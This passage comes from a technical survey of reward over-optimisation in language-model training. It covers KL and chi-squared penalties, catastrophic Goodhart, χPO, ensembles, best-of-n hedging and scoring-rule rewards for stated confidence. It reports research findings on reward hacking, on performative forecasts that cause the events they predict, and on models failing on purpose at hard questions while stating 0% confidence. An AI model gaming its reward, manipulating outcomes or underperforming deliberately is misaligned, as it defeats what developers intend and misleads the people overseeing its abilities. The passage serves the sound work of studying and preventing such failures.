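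π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

To see why it is the best, solve this for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

An answer that starts out a million times rarer than its rival therefore needs a lead of only 13.8β in reward to draw level.

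### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Suppose a group of answers has a tiny total probability q under the reference model, and the policy raises it to a, which is much larger than q but still small. The KL divergence is then about a × ln(a/q). Because q appears only inside a logarithm, the policy can make even extremely rare answers more likely with only a small KL penalty. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much reward those answers get.

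If a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model, answers with a reward above a million have a total probability of one in a trillion. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time gains at least 1,000 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2 sampling, which does almost no optimisation.

If the reward instead exceeds t with probability e^−t, raising the average by G requires a KL divergence of at least G − ln(1 + G). For a gain of 1,000, the minimum is 993 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), about 50,000 times as much as under the first reward.

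Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about the first case. If the rewards of the reference model's answers have a finite average and a heavy tail, then for any target reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. They construct such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This increases the average reward by about c or more, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution ln(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

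The theorem applies to a language model because the reward depends only on the finished text and each token only extends the text. The theorem requires no assumption about how the reward model's error relates to the true value. If the true value has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can hardly change the average true value. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

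The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the total Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no best policy and the outcome depends on the path of training. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow. They are more worried about two variations. If a developer passes the average reward through a function that levels off, the policy soon has little left to gain except a smaller KL penalty, which it can get by returning almost entirely to the reference model's behaviour while keeping a very rare, very large reward. If the developer caps the KL divergence, making the rare exploits more extreme adds almost nothing to the divergence, whereas giving good ordinary answers uses up the amount allowed.

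Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out this failure, and researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can distort the goal. If a trading agent's profits were clipped, any loss beyond the limit would count the same, whether it was large or ruinous.

### Are the errors heavy-tailed in practice?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were roughly normally distributed, while Starling's could have been either light-tailed or heavy-tailed. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, which are closer to what a policy would produce, Starling's scores were also roughly normally distributed.

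Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. The chatbot was so unlikely to write that sequence that the KL penalty would outweigh the gain. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

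The theoretical guarantee that the average true value keeps rising as β falls requires more than light tails, because it also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Under that assumption, the reweighting factor e^(reward/β) splits into one factor for the error and one for the true value, so the policy favours good answers as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. If both tails are also light and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value rises without limit as β falls.

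Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent of the true value, and they give an example of how little it takes to break the guarantee. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For answers with a true value between −1 and 1, the error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model scores all other answers perfectly. If the error had been independent, with a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, answers with a proxy score of 10 would have an average true value of 2. Instead, almost all answers with that score have a true value between −1 and 1, because an error of 9 is far more likely than a true value of 10. Optimising against this reward model therefore gives a worse result than if the error were independent, even though the model scores the best answers more accurately.

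Answer length violates the assumption more directly. In the invented example where quality peaks at 300 words but the learned reward keeps rising, every word past the peak increases the error and lowers the quality. A proxy can also match the true value in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones. For example, an expert's approval may be a good sign that a proposal is sound until a system learns to write proposals that manipulate experts.

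Dependence of this kind probably matters more than heavy tails for today's reward models. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation that would be surprising if errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence, but they can't rule out that the reward models in those experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

### A KL penalty as a way to stop early

Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the penalty's weight. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence on the same curve, much like stopping training early.

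The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. That fits the derivation, because π* has the best possible trade-off between divergence and the learned reward in the formula. The gold reward didn't rise with it, so the gap between the two widened, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other experiments. They caution that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how much the policy changes in each step. This slowed the drift from the starting model and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

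### Using the ratio instead of its logarithm

The chi-squared divergence drops the logarithm. It is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers the policy gives, minus 1. The table compares the two measures for a policy that gives only answers from one group, in the same relative proportions as the reference model gives them.

| Group's share of the reference model's answers | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
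|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 999,999 |

In the example with the 1/t² tail, moving a probability of 0.001 to rewards above a million produces a chi-squared divergence of about a million but a KL divergence of 0.02.

Chi-squared divergence also limits any policy's gain in average reward to at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the divergence. This limit holds for many heavy-tailed rewards, but only if the standard deviation is finite. With the 1/t² tail it is just barely infinite, so a policy that spreads its exploits over rewards of many sizes can achieve a given gain with somewhat less divergence.

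With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by

1 + (r(y) − average reward of the reference model)/β

If this factor is negative for some answer, that answer gets a probability of zero and the other factors adjust. The factor grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

The earlier example with three answers shows the difference. The worst answer, C, is rare but has the highest learned reward. Answers drawn at random from the starting policy have an average true value of 0.743.

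| β | KL: how often the policy gives C | KL: true value | Chi-squared: how often the policy gives C | Chi-squared: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 | 4% | 0.840 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.857 | 5% | 0.877 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 | 12% | 0.842 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.400 | 42% | 0.688 |

With the best β for each penalty, the true value is 0.862 under KL and 0.878 under chi-squared. That difference is small, but a developer who sets β ten times too low loses far less true value under chi-squared, although C still wins if β is low enough.

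Both penalties are small when a model exploits reward-model errors that are common in the reference model's answers. If the reward model overrates a style found in 10% of the reference model's answers, a model that always uses that style has a chi-squared divergence of 9, and one that uses it in half of its answers has a divergence of only 1.8.

### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty by assuming only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the starting policy. The assumption is modest because designers usually pick a proxy for tracking the goal in the behaviour seen so far. The paper defines reward hacking as what occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy.

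To see how the guarantee arises, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has no correlation with the true reward. No policy can raise the average error by more than the square root of its chi-squared divergence, χ², and therefore

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The error doesn't have to be independent of the true value, and it can be arbitrarily large on answers the starting policy almost never gives. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.88. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations for a policy that always gives A, and the actual gain is 1.00. It allows a loss of up to 2.4 for a policy that always gives C, and the actual loss is 2.2. A developer has to estimate r, and there may be no policy with a positive guaranteed gain.

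For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it encounters each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the actions can miss a slow drift. In one of their tests, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a proxy that overweights the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses look almost the same as the starting policy's at every step, but they eventually push patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. In a traffic simulator where the proxy is average speed, the unpenalised policy raises it by blocking motorway on-ramps.

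The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty weight for each method. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
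| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |

For the chatbot, which answers a single prompt, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. Almost all the benefit came from having some penalty. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was 0.13, less than the KL results' standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, although the chi-squared results varied less. In the other settings, switching from actions to occupancy helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared. Chi-squared wasn't always better, since the best result in the pandemic simulator, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on situations but not actions.

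These figures use the weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can't observe. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice than the small differences at the best weight.

### Chi-squared inside the DPO loss

The same idea works without a separate reward model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that direct preference optimization (DPO) over-optimises partly because the KL penalty behind it is too weak. Their method, χPO, changes one line of the DPO loss, replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to combining a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, which makes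 it impossible to recover the reward from the policy.

If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million under the KL penalty and 21 under the combined penalty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model fitted to 1,000 comparisons between answers drawn from the reference model. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe answer worth 0.5. Two other answers each have a probability of one in 2,000, and one is worth 1 and the other nothing. All remaining answers are worth nothing. About 14% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data, so the fitted model may assign the value of 1 to the wrong one. If it does, and β is 0.05, DPO gives that worthless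 answer 96% of the time and χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time. A larger β would prevent DPO's failure here, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no β does.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference model gives often enough, though it needs more comparisons as those answers become rarer. DPO's performance can depend on how well the data cover every policy it might choose, including bad ones. Adding a cross-entropy term on answers from the reference model doesn't give DPO the same guarantee for realistic models. The theorem for χPO assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the policy can represent the best penalised solution. Huang and colleagues also prove that if raters' preferences don't fit a single scale, no method can offer this guarantee, however many comparisons it has.

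They tested both methods on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the average win rate over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

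At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when β is too small or training goes on too long, and even χPO got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. At the same β, it also stayed much closer to the reference model, so some of its advantage comes from stronger regularisation, as with IPO. The experiment doesn't compare the two methods at equal KL divergence.

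### Penalties on the reward itself

A penalty on distance from the reference model discourages all unusual answers alike. If a developer already knows which error in the reward the policy will exploit, they can correct the reward for that error. The most common correction subtracts an amount c from the reward for each token. Under a KL penalty of weight β, this multiplies the best policy's probability of an answer by e^(−c/β) for every token in the answer. The developer can then control length without changing how strongly the policy optimises the rest of the reward.

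In the invented length example, the learned reward rises by 3 points for every hundred words. Subtracting exactly 3 points per hundred words removes the incentive to write more, but it doesn't push the policy towards the ideal length of 300 words. With a smaller penalty, the reward still favours ever longer answers, and with a larger one it favours ever shorter ones. Quality rises up to 300 words and then falls, and a penalty proportional to length can't reproduce that, so something else has to stop the policy at the right length.

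A length correction discourages padding but doesn't change the penalty for any other error. The policies that Rafailov and colleagues trained with a length correction added to DPO still over-optimised, and the policy that Lamparth and colleagues trained in 2026 became more confident in tone under a length penalty. For the newer reward models that already prefer short answers, the correction would have the wrong sign.

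Ensembles require no advance knowledge of the error. A developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points or different samples of the data. Each answer's score is the lowest that any of the models gives it, or the models' average minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose the first model gave A 0.62 and C 0.64, and a second gives A 0.66 and C 0.38. Taking the lower score for each answer puts A ahead by 0.62 to 0.38, and the exploit disappears.

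An ensemble of reward models helps only with mistakes that its members don't share, and models trained on the same comparisons share many. If longer answers usually won those comparisons, every member will learn to reward length, because the easiest feature to learn is the same for all of them.

An ensemble of reward models also doesn't remove a heavy tail. If three models have independent errors that each exceed t with probability 1/t², all three exceed t with probability 1/t⁶. Moving a probability of 0.001 to answers that all three score above a million has a KL divergence of only 0.08. The ensemble therefore needs a bounded reward or a stronger distance penalty, such as chi-squared divergence, which is about 10^30 for the same move.

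Taking the lowest score is one form of pessimism, which means judging each option by the worst estimate that the data support. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the same principle to disagreement between raters by ranking answers by a 1% quantile, which somewhat reduced accuracy. Pessimistic scoring usually has this effect because it also lowers the scores of good answers that are unfamiliar.

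Huang and colleagues show that a chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is 0.1. Its average error on the policy's answers is then at most 0.1 × √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's divergence from the reference model. This limit is 0.2 at a divergence of 3 and 1.0 at a divergence of 99. Subtracting a penalty based on the divergence therefore allows for how wrong the reward model could be about the policy's answers. This works only if the measured error is correct. If the annotators overrate confident answers, the reward model can match their labels perfectly and still push the policy towards those answers.

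### Stopping and hedging at inference time

A developer using best-of-n can limit over-optimisation without training anything by choosing the n at which the true reward peaks, which was 4 in the three-answer example. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the setting at the peak the hacking threshold and study hedging, their term for gentler ways to use the proxy's scores.

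Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n. With many draws, the result approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 1/λ. In the three-answer example, 256 draws with λ = 25 give a true value of about 0.86, more than ordinary best-of-n reaches at any n, because C's tiny lead in score no longer guarantees that it is picked.

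Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has one setting to tune instead of the two in soft best-of-n. It runs ordinary best-of-n but draws n at random, as 1 plus a number from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy scores are rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the reference model is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score. It therefore approximates the policy that KL-penalised training aims for, and a developer can change the strength of optimisation without retraining.

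Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that is too strong as written. They claim that, for best-of-n and similar methods and any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once, which would make the threshold easy to find. A counterexample is a true reward of 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for those in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-4 then has an average true reward of 0.63, best-of-30 has 0.30, and best-of-1,000 has almost 1. The average turns twice, so a search that stopped at the first peak would miss the best setting. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the true reward rises and then falls just once along the proxy's ranking.

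HedgeTune, their algorithm for finding the threshold, needs true scores for a sample of answers as well as proxy scores. Stopping early limits any exploit that needs strong selection, including ones nobody has identified, but it can't help when the proxy's errors are already common in the reference model's answers. In Wahi's example of such a proxy, the best setting is n = 1.

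## Scoring rules used as rewards for stated confidence

A proper scoring rule compares a stated probability with what actually happened, and a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Developers can therefore use the score itself as a reward for a model that states probabilities, which avoids the errors that a policy can exploit in a learned reward model. But the guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecaster has no effect on the event. A forecaster that can influence the event can also raise its score by making the event easier to predict.

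### Why a scoring rule favours certainty

A forecaster who always states the true probability p earns an average score G(p). For both the Brier score and the log score, G(p) is lowest at p = 50% and highest when the outcome is certain. Suppose a forecaster predicting a coin toss can swap the fair coin for one that lands heads 90% of the time. If she reports honestly both times, the swap raises her average Brier score from −0.25 to −0.09.

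Every useful proper scoring rule has this problem, because G is always convex and a convex curve is highest at one of its ends. The forecaster would be indifferent to the swap only if G were flat, but then she would get the same score whatever she reported. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

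### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecaster can change an event just by publishing a forecast, without tampering with anything. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster, human or AI, that knows how likely the event would become after each possible forecast. If q(p) is the event's probability once the forecaster has announced p, then a forecast p is a fixed point when q(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after publication.

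In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The probability of a run is

q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with two inaccurate forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability of a run | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
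| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The forecast with the best score is that a run is certain, and making that forecast causes a run 94.6% of the time. An honest forecast of 10% was also possible and would have left the bank fairly safe. The log score rules out a forecast of 100%, because the loss would be infinite whenever the run didn't happen. Its best forecast is still about 97%, which causes a run about 94% of the time.

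The size of the error follows from the tangent-line construction of proper scoring rules. Since the event's true probability is now q(p), the tangent to G at p gives an average score of G(p) + G′(p)(q(p) − p). For a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 to be the best one, the slope of this expression must be zero, which gives

p − q(p) = q′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

The left side is the error in the forecast. The term q′(p) on the right is the forecaster's influence, or how many points the event's probability rises for each point added to the forecast. For the Brier score, the error is the influence times (p − ½). If the influence is 0.2 everywhere and the only fixed point, where the forecast equals the event's probability, is 80%, then the forecast with the best expected score is 90%, and the event happens 82% of the time. If the influence is negative, as when a warning leads people to prevent what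 it predicts, the forecaster scores best by understating the probability of any event she expects to be more likely than not.

The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence or G is flat at that point, which for the Brier score means a forecast of exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if q is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%. Even if the world dampens the effect of every forecast, so that there is only one fixed point, that point may not have the best score.

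With two outcomes, the Brier error can't exceed half the influence. In simulations with a constant influence, the worst errors reached that limit for influences up to 0.5. Another simulation used 1,000 random linear responses for events with five outcomes, and 948 of the calculations finished. The Euclidean distance between the best forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did. These are toy settings, and nobody knows how strongly a real AI forecaster would influence the events it forecasts.

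### Choosing a rule that limits the error

By the formula, a scoring rule can reduce the error if its G is strongly curved compared with its slope. If G(p) = e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. With K = 50, the best forecast for a forecaster with an influence of 0.5 is wrong by only one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for events with two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the error as small as desired in this way.

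The drawback is that accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 50, a given misreport loses about 70 billion times as much score at a true probability of 75% as at 25%. An AI trained with such a rule may forecast badly wherever the stakes are tiny, and no sensible employer would pay a human expert so unevenly. Other rules that keep the error this small have the same problem, because if G′/G″ is at most 1/K wherever G is rising, G′ must grow at least as fast as e^(Kp). The stakes therefore become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

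For events with three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. An exponential curve in the probability of one outcome does not change when probability moves between the other two, so the forecaster has no reason to divide that probability honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every other proper rule also has this limit, and that the smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

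Even when the error is tiny, the scoring rule determines which fixed point the forecaster chooses. With G(p) = e^(Kp) and a large K, the newspaper's AI would forecast a run at close to 90%. With the mirror image, e^(K(1 − p)), it would forecast close to 10%. Neither rule would lead it to 60%. A designer who knows which outcome is better can choose the curve that leads to it, but the AI then has a strong incentive other than accuracy.

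The designer can instead publish a forecast, record what happens, and then adjust the forecast to fit the recorded outcomes as if they were fixed, rather than optimising the forecast and its outcome together. After enough rounds, under suitable conditions, the forecast settles at a fixed point. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. The procedure can therefore still end in a bank run, but that depends on the starting forecast, not on a search for a better score. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of prediction markets, forecasts also end up close to fixed points if each trader has little weight. Earlier work proposed asking AI forecasters only about worlds in which nobody acts on the forecast.

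Designers can also check for manipulation directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert whose forecasts can change the outcome and a user who can carry out audits. He shows that strictly proper rules do not deter manipulation in this model, and constructs a simple class of rules that do deter it.

### Rewarding an answer and a stated confidence

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence has even more control over what it is scored on, because it can always give a wrong answer on purpose, even when it can't give a correct one.

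Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and cites studies in which models became overconfident after such training. Replacing this reward with a score for the stated confidence is much worse, because a model can always get the best possible Brier score, 0, by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0%.

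In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with only the Brier score as its reward and another with only the log score. Neither model's accuracy exceeded 0.03% on any of the four question sets.

Damani and colleagues instead add the two rewards. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If the model states the true probability c that its answer is correct, its average reward is c − c(1 − c) = c². This rises with c, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

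They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In their version, one or both of those paragraphs are sometimes missing, so the model has good reason to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other data sets.

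| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by at most one point. A model can reach a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy for every question, so it also matters whether its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one 69% of the time with the combined reward, and 50% of the time, which is chance level, with the correctness reward. On mathematics problems, the combined reward cut the calibration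 error from 0.26 to 0.10. One variant, which first trained the model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, had the best calibration on mathematics but lost considerable accuracy on other subjects.

### How large the correctness reward must be

The combined reward is safe partly because of the weight on the Brier term. Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards are safe. Let R(c) and W(c) be the rewards for right and wrong answers given with confidence c. They require that honest confidence is always optimal, and that a model which reports honestly never earns less on average by being more likely to be right. Two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a reward to meet these requirements.

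The first condition makes the rule proper:

R′(c)/(1 − c) = −W′(c)/c ≥ 0

The second is that R(c) is at least as large as W(c) as c approaches 0, so a correct answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much reward as a wrong one.

The second condition comes from the slope of the expected honest reward, G(c) = cR(c) + (1 − c)W(c). Differentiating gives R − W + cR′ + (1 − c)W′. The last two terms add up to zero for a proper rule, so the slope is R(c) − W(c). As confidence increases, R never falls and W never rises, so this slope is smallest at c = 0. If it isn't negative there, G never falls.

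If a developer gives the Brier term a weight of k, the reward at stated confidence c is R(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and W(c) = −kc² for a wrong one. At c = 0, the gap between them is 1 − k, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. Damani and colleagues' reward, with k = 1, is exactly at the limit. With k = 2, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 2c² − c, which is negative for any c between 0 and 50%. A model with a 40% chance of being right would get −0.08 on average from an honest attempt and 0 from a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

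A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence close to 0% earns about 0 under all four rewards. When the log score is added to the correctness reward, an honest attempt earns c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c) on average. This is negative until c reaches about 0.648, so a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt on a wider range of questions. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt.

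| Reward | 20% chance of being right | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

A model may try hard on easy questions and fail on purpose on difficult ones. Its overall accuracy may still rise during training, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss the problem.

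### Deliberately wrong answers in training

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward and measured its accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions. Their version of HotpotQA removes two of the sources at random. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
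|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness plus log score at weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 42.6% | 31.4% |

On the modified HotpotQA questions, the results match the theory well. The log reward reduced accuracy more than the doubled Brier score did, and both caused proportionally larger losses on harder questions. With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%, which counted as a wrong answer. With the safe reward that uses a single Brier term, accuracy stayed within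 a point of that under the correctness reward on all three difficulty levels.

The mathematics results are harder to explain. On DeepMath, both unsafe rewards brought accuracy to almost zero, even on easy questions that the model trained for correctness solved 53% of the time. On BigMath, the doubled Brier score did almost no harm, even on hard questions that the model solved only 32% of the time. This may be partly because an average of 32% can come from a mixture of questions the model nearly always solves and questions it almost never solves. For a question with a 2% chance of success, the expected reward for stating confidence honestly is about −0.02, so the model gains very little by failing on purpose and loses almost no accuracy if it does. Tan and colleagues leave to future work the question of when a model will exploit an unsafe reward.

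The last row of the table shows how a developer can make the log score safe. With a weight of k on the log term, R is at least as large as W whenever the confidence is above 1/(1 + e^(1/k)). Tan and colleagues set k to 1/ln 202, about 0.19, which puts this limit at 1/203. The lowest confidence their models could state was 1/202, so failing could never earn a higher reward than succeeding. A developer can get the same protection by clipping, which treats any confidence below the limit as if it were the limit. If confidence is clipped at 1%, k can be at most about 0.22.

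Clipping or rounding stated confidence has little effect on honesty. If the model may state only certain values, such as whole percentages, a proper scoring rule still leads it to state the allowed value just above or just below its true probability.

### Does boundedness protect the Brier score?

Damani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to the Brier score being bounded and the log score being unbounded. They prove that their method works for any bounded proper scoring rule if the correctness reward is large enough compared with the score, and they note that the log score can make answering wrongly worthwhile.

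The first part of this claim is correct. A bounded rule limits how much worse a right answer can score than a wrong one when both are given low confidence, so a large enough correctness reward makes up the difference. For the Brier score, that difference is at most 1. But a bounded rule doesn't guarantee that the developer has chosen a large enough reward. The model exploited the doubled Brier score even though it is also bounded.

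The reward doesn't need to be bounded either. Tan and colleagues test a hybrid reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. As with the log score, the penalty for a confident wrong answer has no limit. But at a confidence of 0%, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so the second condition holds. The expected reward for reporting confidence honestly is c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c), which rises from 0 to 1 as the chance of being right rises from 0% to 100%.

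The log score fails because the reward for a right answer includes ln c, which falls without limit as the confidence c approaches zero. No fixed correctness reward can fully offset this, but a larger one shrinks the range of confidences where G falls. For example, with a correctness reward of 5 and a log weight of 1, G falls only at confidences below about 0.7%. Unlimited penalties for confident wrong answers don't cause this problem, because they only strengthen the incentive to be right.

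A reward that never favours a wrong answer over a right one can still train a model poorly. Accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 33% with the hybrid reward and 53% with the correctness reward, and on hard ones it was 29% and 42%. On the other data sets, the two rewards gave accuracies within about three points of each other. The lower accuracy on DeepMath may be due to the small difference between the hybrid rewards for right and wrong answers. This difference is always 1 under the correctness reward, but for an answer with a confidence of 10% it is only 0.2 with the single Brier term and 0.11 with the hybrid. The model therefore gains very little by solving a question it expects to get wrong, so the signal to improve on hard questions is weak.

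### Building a safe reward from many users

Another way to derive a safe reward is to start from the users. Each user has a cutoff t and wants the model to answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. For any one cutoff, a fixed penalty for wrong answers gives the model the right incentive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried stating the cutoff in each prompt and setting the penalty to match, but the model barely changed how often it declined to answer. They then had the model state a confidence instead and averaged the reward over all cutoffs.

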